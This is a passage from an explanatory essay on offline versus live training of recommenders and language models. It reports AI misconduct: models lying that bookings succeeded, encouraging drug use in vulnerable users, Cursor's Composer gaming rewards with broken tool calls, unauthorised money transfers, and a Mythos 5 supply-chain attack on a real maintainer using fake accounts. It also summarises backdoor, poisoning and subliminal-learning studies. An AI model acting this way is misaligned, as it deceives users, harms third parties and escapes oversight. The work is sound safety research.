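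A short experiment may miss the effects of a slow feedback loop. In an invented example, a feed that moved attitudes by 0.03 standard deviations a month would move them by 0.09 in three months, too little for Nyhan and colleagues to rule out, and by 1.8 in five years, an enormous change. Real effects may level off long before that, and Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook. But their design couldn't measure the cumulative effect of those earlier years. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the YouTube study, acknowledge practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

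Longer experiments would still miss some effects. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States during the 2020 study, so changing the feeds of several thousand hardly affects the data its models train on. Media companies also keep producing for the same audience. Chaney and colleagues suggest that recommenders may eventually change what companies such as Netflix and Amazon produce. An experiment comparing individuals on one platform would miss this change, because both groups choose from the same supply. Measuring such effects would require separate groups of users large enough to have their own models and perhaps their own producers.

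The null results are still strong evidence against the popular idea that a few sessions of slanted recommendations radicalise most viewers. They are weaker evidence about small groups of especially susceptible people. They also concern political attitudes, while the simulations concern what people want to watch or read. The experiments provide much better evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they change what people believe.

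### Randomised exposure

The most direct remedy for missing evidence is to show some items at random. If the news site gives article B one view in twenty, then 20,000 views will include 1,000 of B, enough to raise its measured click rate from 8% to about 9.8%. The site loses no clicks if B is as good as A, but about 80 out of 2,000 if B's true rate is only 2%. The number of test views grows with the number of items, so a site with 100,000 articles would need 100 million views to test each one this thoroughly.

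Random exposure also makes importance weighting possible. If B has a known 5% chance of appearing, the developer can count each logged click on B 20 times when evaluating a policy that always shows B. In preliminary tests with repeated training, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users' behaviour less alike and increase the value they got. They advise developers to at least log which recommendations were in place when people made choices.

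Exposure stays narrow if 95% of views are unchanged, and a little randomness can even speed up changes in preferences. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the recommender that had access to the user's interests, those interests drifted faster, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. The best protection in their simulations was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to appear too often.

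Randomised exposure requires live interaction, because the items in an old log have already been chosen. A dull news article shown at random wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but a random video about self-harm or a fake cancer cure could do serious damage. A site can limit random choices to items its staff have screened, though it then learns nothing about the rest. For ordinary articles and songs, occasionally showing random screened items seems safer in the long run than learning strictly offline, which would leave the system's early mistakes in place.

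The benefit depends on how the developer uses the results. Using them to correct B's click rate doesn't reward the system for changing what readers want. But if the developer uses the same experiment to find which recommendations keep people clicking for months, the results will reflect any such changes, and the incentive to cause them is no longer hidden.

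## Stored data against fresh interaction in training language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice between stored and fresh data. In post-training, the stages after pretraining, they try to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. They can collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the model on the stored judgements. Or they can have the model write new answers throughout training, score each one, and reinforce those with high scores.

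Fresh answers are on-policy data, which the system being trained produces itself. They don't have to involve live interaction, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem, and a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's judgements, can score a letter or a poem. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes who wrote the answers from whether the dataset is fixed. For safety, it also matters whether the system's answers reach the public during training.

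| Training data | Who writes the answers | Who or what judges them | Does training reach the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public file of preference pairs | People or other models | People, before training | No |
| A file of the model's own earlier answers | The model, before training | People or a reward model | No |
| Fresh answers to maths problems | The model, during training | A checking program | No |
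| Fresh answers to users | The version in service | The users | Yes |

### Learning from stored pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on stored pairs without a reward model or any new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that earlier reinforcement learning methods pursued:

maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π₀).

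Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the reference model, usually the model before this stage. The KL divergence, the average of log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) over answers sampled from π, measures how far the new model π has moved from π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

The best policy for this goal multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

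r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

A standard model of human choice assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(x,w) − r(x,l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The developer can then fit the policy to the stored choices by minimising

−log σ( β log[ π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) ] − β log[ π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ] ).

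In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as existing methods at summarising, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text.

The weakness of this loss is that it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two judged answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, which leaves 80% for all other answers. Training could raise the preferred answer to 20% and lower the rejected one to 5%, or it could lower them to 4% and 1%. The loss is the same in both cases because the preferred answer is four times as likely as the rejected one. But in the second case, the total probability of the unjudged answers rises from 80% to 95%.

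Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, cite several groups who saw DPO make both answers in a pair less likely in practice. This can be an improvement if the network generalises well enough to shift the probability to a better answer outside the pair. Otherwise, a bad answer may become more likely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss has no direct way to make a good answer more likely if it is missing from the pairs.

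Song and colleagues prove that poor coverage removes any guarantee of performance. Their example has three possible answers, and the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose the rewards DPO learns for those two are both too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each of them then has about 10% less probability than it should, and the missing probability goes to the third answer. The two errors cancel in the loss, so it doesn't change. But the KL divergence is infinite, since the reference model never gives the third answer, and the policy is therefore infinitely bad by the standard of the original goal. A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, which makes the divergence finite but possibly very large.

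A model that trains on fresh answers would write the third answer at some point, and that answer would then incur the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. The data therefore only have to cover policies within that distance, while DPO needs data that cover every policy. The guarantee can still be weak, because even within that distance some answers can become many times more likely than they were under the reference model. The reward model also learned from the same stored pairs, so it may extrapolate wrongly when it scores an answer unlike any of them.

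To get some of the benefit with fewer resources, Song and colleagues built a hybrid of the two approaches. It learns preferences from stored pairs and generates fresh answers, which nobody judges, only to measure its KL divergence. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 instead of 69. The gain came from the model's own samples, without any contact with the outside world.

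### How much fresh answers help

In 2024 it was an open question whether fresh answers were worth generating. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by keeping the loss the same and changing only the source of the answers. The model that judged the fresh answers was trained on the same stored pairs as the offline model, so the online method had no additional human judgements. At equal KL divergence, the online method still generally did better on all four datasets, and its best results were higher. The gap was smaller on two of the datasets, one of which covered harmlessness.

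Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage or the quality of the stored answers explains the gap, and found neither explanation convincing. Making the stored answers more like the starting model's own did help. Offline training made models better at picking the better of two answers but worse at writing one. Using larger models did not close the gap. Song and colleagues' proof that poor coverage can cause this kind of failure is compatible with these results, but coverage is probably not the only cause.

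Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often a model's training answers were replaced with new ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on requests from old ChatGPT conversations, where a reward model scored them. Even the offline version learned from the model's own answers, but these were all generated before training began.

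| Training | Correct answers on a maths test | Win rate on a chat test, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on answers written before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO with new answers every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO with new answers at every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

On the maths test, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. A developer can therefore get most of the gain by alternating between generating a batch of answers and training on it. No live users took part, and the tests measured only performance.

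Results also depend on which model wrote the stored answers. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a model improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on answers it had written itself. When the answers came from a different model, the gains were never more than 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. This too is a result about performance, and the difference comes from the origin of the data. A model's own answers can all be generated in the laboratory.

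### How much earlier ability a model loses

Training on a new task can erase abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter language model maths, science questions and tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy stored answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. They ran each method dozens of times with different settings. At the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. A robot that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

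Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Training it only on its own correct answers moves it towards 90% A and 10% B. They prove that, among policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, about 0.7. If the stored demonstrations all contain B, fine-tuning moves the model towards 100% B, which is also always right but has a KL divergence of about 3.0.

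KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. To find out why reinforcement learning changes models less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, two of which used fresh answers and two stored ones. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Using fresh answers reduced forgetting, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

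However, stored data can also preserve earlier abilities if training on it changes the model little enough. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the model least, then trained on a fixed set of them. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results.

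Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that earlier comparisons changed too many things at once. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the word probabilities of a larger teacher. Either model can write the text on which their probabilities are compared, so the researchers could change which model wrote it and keep everything else the same. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

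The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made much less difference than the learning rate. The best accuracy on the tasks themselves was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The student's own text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

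Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs from many settings, so a badly chosen learning rate can't easily explain their result. The two findings may be consistent if forgetting depends mainly on how much training changes the model. Using fresh answers is one way to limit that change, and smaller updates may be another. Both groups measured abilities but didn't test whether a model kept its safety training.

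*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. It trained a small model to behave like a larger one that had been given safety instructions. The small model scored higher on a safety test when it learned from its own answers than when it learned from stored answers, and about 4 points higher on an unrelated medical test. The benefit came from the source of the text, and no live users were involved.

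### Learning the wrong lesson from a score

Training on fresh answers helps a model raise its score, but the score may be faulty. A model is reward hacking when it scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking in large models is more than a collection of isolated bugs, because these models have so many possible actions and can reason about how they are evaluated.

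Language models can learn to exploit flaws in their reward without live interaction. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in models trained on maths problems in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. When models began to exploit shortcuts, the main directions of their parameter updates changed much more than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the cheating and better preserved performance on the task. The reward signal caused the cheating, and the researchers measured performance rather than harm to anyone.

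Training on stored pairs does not prevent over-optimisation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline and online training both optimised an imperfect measure of what people wanted, and both first improved the answers and then made them worse as the model moved further from its starting point. But when a model writes fresh answers, some may also exploit a scoring flaw that no stored answer exploits, and training can then reinforce that behaviour.

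### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

A developer could try to correct a faulty score by letting the system learn from how people react. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, include this idea in a broader argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think imitating people can't take AI far beyond human ability, and that future agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, a program for proving theorems, which started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

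They concede that such agents would increase some risks. People would have fewer opportunities to step in, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also see safety benefits. A fixed system can become badly suited to a world that has changed, for example after a pandemic or a hardware failure, while an agent that keeps learning can adjust. The agent could also recognise that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. Users could report how satisfied they are, and a network would use their reports to adjust what the agent is rewarded for. A factory agent told to make paperclips could then be corrected long before it used up the Earth's resources.

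Finally, physical experiments take time, which might slow down an AI system that is improving itself. That benefit would not apply to software agents that get results within seconds.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it depends on people's reactions being a reliable guide. An agent whose reward falls when people complain can raise it by ending the harm, hiding the harm, or talking people out of complaining. Adjusting the reward to fit user satisfaction leaves the last two options open. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly rejects the idea that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton themselves call for more research and say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

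### Training on what users like

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the reward is a user's approval. They started with a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the latest conversations and ratings, then used the new version to produce the next batch of conversations.

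Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one scenario, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded it for encouraging them, so the model learned to encourage them.

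The model could also learn whom to manipulate. Williams and colleagues gave some simulated users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from these cues and gave the others appropriate advice. A tester who looked at conversations with 100 random users would have a 13% chance of missing the vulnerable group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no decline. Adding safety data to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the manipulative behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

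This experiment measured safety directly and involved no real people. Williams and colleagues attribute the model's behaviour to imperfect feedback, and expect other training methods to produce it too. But repeated rounds of training probably made it worse, because each later round could build on what earlier rounds had taught the model. A single round on a stored file could only have reinforced the few bad answers that the original model gave.

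OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

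OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent it from releasing a sycophantic model. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Choosing a model by how well users like it is an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

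By 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. The reward signal was the likely cause of the behaviour, and the number of users made the behaviour a serious risk. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a fault that harms one user in 10,000 could harm 50,000 people in a week. Live use revealed what the offline tests had missed, but only after the update had reached the public. OpenAI described safety concerns such as emotional over-reliance but did not measure how many people were harmed.

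Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, goes further and continually trains on live sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. Cursor uses real sessions because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer.

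In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second when monitoring showed a fall in the editing rate, and changed the reward.

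Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't done. This supports Silver and Sutton's hope that objections can correct a system, at least where users can judge the result. A programmer can check code by running it, but someone who wants reassurance may be pleased with a harmful answer.

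Cursor monitors averages, which would also be a poor way to find behaviour aimed at a few people. If Composer stopped editing for 2% of users with typical habits, the overall editing rate would fall by just 2%. Both of Composer's known hacks came from the reward signal, and Cursor reports measures of performance, not safety. Cursor's users respond within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours between responses, which would give users a finished result to judge but also an agent more time to act before anyone could object.

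## What a model trained offline brings to deployment

Composer learns from live sessions, but like other language models it was first pretrained on a fixed record of text. It took no actions during pretraining, so it could not harm anyone. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a system that only predicts would also be comparatively safe to use after training.

### The case for a pure predictor

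*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is everything between the world and the training data. People write about events, some of their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. Predicting such text well requires knowledge of the world that produced it. Users can draw on this knowledge by conditioning the model, which means supplying text and letting the model predict what goes with it. Given notes from the start of a research project, a good enough predictor could write the report the researcher would have finished a year later.

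Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They assume the model aims only to predict, but its training score can't confirm this. A loose collection of rules of thumb could also score well on the training text, and so could an agent that predicts accurately in order to gain power later. They think training is more likely to produce a genuine predictor than a system with some other intended goal, because prediction is such a simple goal. But they warn that a developer who knows only that a model was trained on prediction can't safely use it for anything, since it could behave in any way in unfamiliar situations.

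The predictor must also be myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues tested for much the same property. Pretraining favours myopia because a model's predictions can't change the next word in the file.

Users of a predictive model have to ask for the right prediction. If a text looks like the work of a malicious AI system, an accurate predictor will continue it as that system would, and users may not realise whose writing the model is predicting. Users can also condition the model only on the kind of data it observes, not directly on facts about the world. For example, they can put a newspaper's name in a prompt, but anyone can type that name, so it doesn't establish that the newspaper published the text.

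### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to build a predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced their design, Scientist AI, as a system that could help human researchers and check the actions of AI agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe how they would train it and why they expect it to be safe.

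Scientist AI begins by relabelling the training data. In a novel, a robot might say "I must not be switched off", and an ordinary language model learns to continue such sentences. Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that a character in a certain book said it. The predictor then has to explain why someone would write the sentence, and has less reason to adopt the robot's wish as its own. The predictor learns from this dataset to estimate the probability that any statement is true.

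Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the fixed dataset and the developer's starting assumptions. This is stricter than offline learning because it also rules out choosing between finished predictors based on what happens when people use them. Choosing a model through a trial with real users, like the one that favoured the flattering GPT-4o, would break this rule.

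In use, a guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the log-odds, log( p/(1 − p) ), would rise by more than a set threshold. This choice of measure affects which risks the guardrail stops. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the answer. But if answering would raise the chance from 50% to 51%, the log-odds rise by only 0.04, so the guardrail allows the answer even though it adds about eleven times as much probability of harm.

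Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that a serious deception would require the predictor to underestimate harm across many related questions, and that training does not favour such a pattern. In a hypothetical case, a disaster happens only if the predictor wrongly answers "safe" to 20 questions, each with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 wrong is about 1 in 10²⁶. But if one false belief produces all the wrong answers, the chance could be close to 5%. Much of the argument depends on the proof's assumption that coordinated patterns of this sort are rare among the predictors that training might start from.

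The proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from people misusing an honest predictor. It assumes that nobody chose the observations to mislead the system. The relabelling step is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm, so Scientist AI remains a design whose safety in practice has not been shown.

### When a predictor gets goals and tools

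Both arguments rely on the premise that the predictor's outputs are chosen for accuracy. This premise can fail even if the predictor doesn't change, because something else can start choosing outputs for their effects.

One way is to use it for planning. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a planner that always takes the action after which the cameras are predicted to show the most happy people. It could easily pick an action that makes people look happy on camera when they aren't. The prediction would be correct, so making the predictor more accurate wouldn't help. A planner that considers more actions is also more likely to find such an action, just as a wider search finds more overrated actions in Q-learning.

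Another way is to carry out the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would seize computers to improve its forecasts only if it was predicting an agent that would do so. A forecast of what such an agent would type next is harmless as text, but if a developer connects the model to a command line and prompts it to continue as an agent, the computer executes the forecast as a command.

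Developers also train most agents further, with rewards for finishing tasks or pleasing people. Bengio and colleagues think the usual training on human ratings can produce unintended goals, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model is still best understood as a predictor after such training. Pretraining gives these models no incentive to influence the world, but the later training does.

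Scientist AI allows for agents too, but puts the goal-seeking part in separate code that people can inspect, while the predictor checks each proposed action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, where the predictor would first forecast the consequences. The paper treats this check as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to dangers that arise inside the predictor, so it doesn't cover an agent built around it.

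### Harmful traits from fixed data

A model can also pick up harmful conduct directly from a fixed dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

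A second dataset contained the same flawed code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered more than the code itself, so a developer who only checks each file for flaws could miss the important difference between the datasets.

In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a marker appeared in the prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never without it. This behavior came entirely from stored data, yet an inspector who didn't know about the marker would probably have approved the model for release.

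Screening the data may not be enough either. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher. It named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another experiment, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers also deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions.

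A short calculation suggests how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about g·δ, where g records how strongly the output responds to each weight. Training the student to match that output moves its weights by a small positive multiple of (g·δ)g. The part of this step that points along δ is proportional to

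(g·δ) × (g·δ) = (g·δ)²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, each example moves the student towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the input is about. The proof in the paper covers one small training step from a shared starting point. In the experiments, the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which fits this explanation and also limits the danger. It is greatest for a company that trains new versions of a model on the old version's outputs.

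Outsiders can add harmful data on purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included a small number of poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. About 250 of them were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest and they made up roughly 0.00016% of its data. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* concludes that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

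If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, a larger dataset doesn't protect the model, and it gives attackers more places to hide a document. Before this experiment, it was natural to expect that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the data, which becomes harder as datasets grow. Gibberish is a nuisance at worst, though, and the experiment doesn't establish that so few documents could teach a complicated harmful behaviour that survives later safety training.

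The record can affect a model's conduct even if nobody intends harm. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that contained different amounts of writing about AI. They described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made misaligned choices more common, while extra documents about AI behaving well reduced their share from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened after further training but did not disappear.

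This lets developers improve a model before it acts. It is also relevant to Scientist AI's relabelling, which should make a predictor less likely to copy the AI characters it reads about. However, the models were small by current standards, and choosing an answer in a described situation is easier than behaving well over hours of work.

None of this misconduct affects anyone during training. The effect of the insecure code is a deferred risk. A model that learned by acting could acquire the same trait, but its developers might notice it during training. Poisoning and traits learned from a teacher model's numbers are closer to created risks, because a program that learned only from its own trials in a sandbox would not learn from strangers' documents or another model's output.

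### Feedback when the weights are frozen

Freezing the weights after release prevents these traits from getting stronger through training. But a model's behaviour also depends on its context (the text it can currently read), and an agent's actions add to that text.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in models with fixed weights. In one simulation, a model wrote a social media post, received data on its engagement, and used the data to write a better one. Engagement rose over repeated rounds, but so did toxicity. In another, an agent trying to pay a bill received an error because the account held too little money. It could respond by moving money from a different account without the user's authorisation. The error gave the agent a reason to try this, even though its aim hadn't changed.

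Pan and colleagues conclude that tests on a fixed set of prompts miss the worst of this behaviour, because the prompts don't change in response to what the model does. The failed payment appears only once the agent tries to pay. Its first unauthorised transfer is a deferred risk, because a model that practised on such errors might have learned to ask the user. If the weights then stay frozen and nobody changes the instructions, other copies of the agent will keep responding to the same error in the same way. The lack of correction creates these repetitions, as it did the heating controller's later burst pipes.

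Agents now work for much longer than they did in 2024, and the record of their work is often too long for them to read at once. Many therefore use compaction, in which a model condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. A mistaken assumption in the summary then looks like an established fact. If each summary has a 2% chance of introducing a false assumption, and later summaries always keep it, there is a 64% chance that the agent is working from at least one after 50 summaries. Starting a new conversation clears the error, unless the agent has saved it in a file or published it.

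Some recent evidence suggests that false beliefs do grow in this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that attacked a real person while describing them as part of a simulation. The further the model got in its task, the more often it said, when asked, that the person was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

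### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

That attack happened in July 2026, when the Institute (UK AISI) was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. In each run, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately enabled, as was standard for the Institute's hacking tests at the time, and that Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

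In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target may use. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the Institute's total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

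Severe cases like this seem to be rare among all of a company's model runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, three of which the company had reported on 30 July and one from January. But most tasks give a model no reason or means to attack anyone, so nine runs out of 43 is a better guide to how this model behaved when it had a hard hacking task and a live connection.

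The incident is also evidence about whether conduct carries over from closed environments to the live one. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An exercise can include fictional people the model is supposed to deceive, and the skills this takes also work on real people. To behave well, the model has to notice whether the people are real and act accordingly.

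### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack to see whether better information would have stopped it. They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the compaction summary it would continue from. They added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model work for up to 50 more turns. A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing could reach the outside world.

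After an average of about four added pieces of information, Mythos 5 would usually say, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When a section telling the model not to attack was also added, the model attacked in only three of 25 samples. This supports Anthropic's advice to testers to state limits as instructions instead of describing the environment. With so few samples, though, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be a serious problem for an agent that companies run millions of times.

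Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

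The gap resembles the one between recorded and simulated driving. Asking a model whether an attack would be wrong tests its judgement of a situation someone else has described, whereas the task tests what it does after hours of its own work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

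They also looked for faulty reasoning. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer must be an AI, even though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes had been random, some would have favoured the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had similarly diagnosed motivated reasoning in its own incidents.

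If practice in simulations helped teach the model to explain away real people, closed environments created this part of the risk, but that is still a hypothesis. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning in its Mythos 5 incident and could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common in newer models, and credits updated training environments for the improvement. If that is right, closed training can also fix the problem.

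### The same temptation in 100 simulated exercises

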